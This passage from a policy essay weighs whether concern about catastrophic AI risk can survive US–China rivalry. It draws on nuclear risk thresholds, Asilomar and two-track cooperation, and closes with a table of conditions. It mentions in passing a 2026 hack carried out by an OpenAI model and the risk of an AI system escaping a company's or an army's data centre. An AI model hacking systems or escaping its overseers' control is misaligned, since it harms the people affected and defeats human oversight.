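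Khlaaf and Myers West also supply the best evidence against their own pessimism. American researchers created the first formal risk thresholds for nuclear technology during the arms race with the Soviet Union. One of the leading figures, Chauncey Starr, was an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, thought Truman was right to use the bomb, and wanted the United States to win the arms race. He still proposed a strict limit on the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people a year, the level that people already accept in ordinary life.

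His limits applied to power stations, though. Abiri cites a Harvard study of the weapons programme, whose leaders went ahead with tests without understanding what fallout would do. They were more afraid that deterrence would fail. Rivalry left much less room for safety in the weapons programme than in the civilian industry.

Strict thresholds would also be hard to apply to superintelligence. It doesn't exist yet, so nobody can estimate its failure rate from past failures, as engineers do with valves.

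### Warnings that sound like tactics

An associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk* (2025) that he had long wondered why even a threat to survival could not unite people, and concluded that defining the risk had itself become a contest. When Americans stress existential risk from frontier models, their companies appear as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on ethics favours its regulatory experience, and China's description of safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

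Americans are just as suspicious. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared in Washington with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of a policy group funded by Meta said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, makes a more considered case for distrust, arguing that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to avoid their limits.

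Suspicion can also weaken people in each country who favour caution. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai meeting said this made things very hard for Chinese advocates of guardrails.

But governments also distrust their own companies. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. So distrust of motives can undermine rivalry as well as cooperation. Distrust also didn't stop the two presidents from agreeing on a dialogue in 2026, though it is a better explanation of why they agreed on so little.

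NIPP's comparison with trade is also imperfect, because a country that secretly builds an AI system it can't control endangers itself, whereas one that secretly subsidises its steelmakers gains from cheating. But if the country's leaders don't believe in that danger, cheating will look as attractive as it does in trade.

### The case for keeping rivalry in

Some of the same history supports the opposite conclusion, that concern for humanity gets into policy mainly when it is tied to national security. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Security specialists have also argued for caution on security grounds. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, said that the real danger for each country was rushing to use unsafe systems,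 not falling behind.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that concern about the shared danger has too much influence on governments. It says they set up frontier AI task forces and write rules for hypothetical systems while neglecting surveillance and workers' rights. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about superintelligence never affects what governments do.

Appeals that leave out rivalry have a poor record. The 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause did not mention China, and no leading laboratory paused. Sears's cases also suggest that a threat to humanity is seldom enough to make great powers act. But most of the bills in Congress that mentioned both threats failed too, so leaving out China may not be why the appeals failed.

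Rivals can also fear the same accident for selfish reasons. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in AI safety that doesn't require it to trust China, share its best models or slow down. *Against racing to AGI* goes further, arguing that racing is in nobody's self-interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe and winning may not bring complete domination. If so, a hawk who judged his country's interests correctly would oppose racing even if he didn't care about humanity. He would have to concede less to accept the Sydney paper's argument, but that argument leaves the race unchanged.

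A severe incident might change which of the two threats ranks higher. The closest thing to a test came in September 2026, after the hack by OpenAI's model and the public warnings from AI company employees. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting. Altman suggested that the two could share a Nobel peace prize for a deal, which he thought might fit on one page.

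The fear changed what the presidents talked about more than what they were willing to do. When a reporter asked Trump that month whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, he answered that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The hack came from an American model and had nothing to do with China, so his answer is good evidence for the collapse thesis. But as far as anyone knows, the hack killed nobody, and a disaster with thousands of victims could have a very different effect.

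An accident may not be necessary. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to set rules for combining DNA from different organisms, after voluntarily pausing some of their experiments. Abiri points out that the research continued for decades without a documented public health incident. The scientists had not waited for the Soviet Union to stop, and Soviet weapons scientists were meanwhile taking up the same techniques in secret. A hawk could reasonably hold this against the example, but the scientists' restraint didn't end the United States' lead in biotechnology.

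### Two separate tracks

Governments could perhaps keep the two threats separate, competing with a rival over military AI, chips and markets while a different group of officials works with it on accidents. Bessent described the agreement on military decisions in roughly these terms in November 2026, and Max's theory of "fragmented coexistence" is about the same arrangement.

Kreps and colleagues discuss a more formal version. They consider traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and suggest other models, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. The Tsinghua professor in Inquirer would also give up on a single framework. He thinks countries should stop trying to agree on the main risk and see how well different systems of rules work in practice.

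Separate tracks have advantages. Nobody has to decide which threat matters more, and a quarrel over tariffs need not end the exchange of test methods. The smallpox campaign worked this way during the Cold War. Separate tracks also describe American policy in late 2026 better than total collapse does, because officials were still putting some effort into the dialogue while others wrote the chip rule.

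But the same AI models are often on both the military and civilian tracks. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that the armed forces are adopting commercial models without clearly separating military models from commercial ones. Loss of control is also a risk on both tracks, since a system could escape from a company's data centre or an army's. If cooperation covered only civilian AI, the most secret projects, which outsiders are least able to check, would have no shared rules.

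Chips are on both tracks too, because a government can withhold them from China or bargain with them. When a decision involves both tracks, the department with more staff and clearer legal powers will probably win.

### Conditions for holding or failing

Most of the causes of collapse depend on arrangements that governments could change, so collapse is a strong tendency but not a certainty. Its likelihood depends on conditions that a reader can look for.

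| What to check | A combined position should hold if | It should fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | An office responsible for loss of control has its own budget and can delay a model | The office only gives advice, or depends on an agency whose main job is competing with China |
| The conditional promise | The government has published what it would accept as proof that China had stopped, and what it would do in return | Officials say they will stop if China does, but define neither |
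| Costs at home | Rules made in the name of safety cost domestic developers time or money | They cost only foreign developers |
| Export controls | The government has said what China could do to have a control relaxed | Each new safety worry is a reason to tighten controls, and none is ever a reason to bargain |
| Thresholds | Officials set a limit before any model reaches it, and keep it after a rival releases a better model | They loosen the limit when a rival catches up |
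| Warnings | Each government has told the other about an accident of its own | Each warns only about the other's systems |
| Overlap | Someone has the authority to decide when safety talks and competition collide | The question goes to whichever department is stronger |

The conditional promise is probably the most useful row, though no single row is conclusive. A government could publish its terms in an afternoon without giving up any of its lead, and it would have to act on them only if China accepted. If Washington or Beijing still has no such terms after a year of dialogue, it probably doesn't want the other side to accept.

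The American budget request due in early 2027 should show whether any office that works on loss of control has its own funding, which will be an early check on institutions. A severe accident would test several rows at once. If the country where it happened limited its own developers within a few months, without waiting for its rival to do the same, that would be strong evidence that the ranking had changed. If it instead responded with new export controls and a larger military budget, the collapse thesis would have passed its hardest test.
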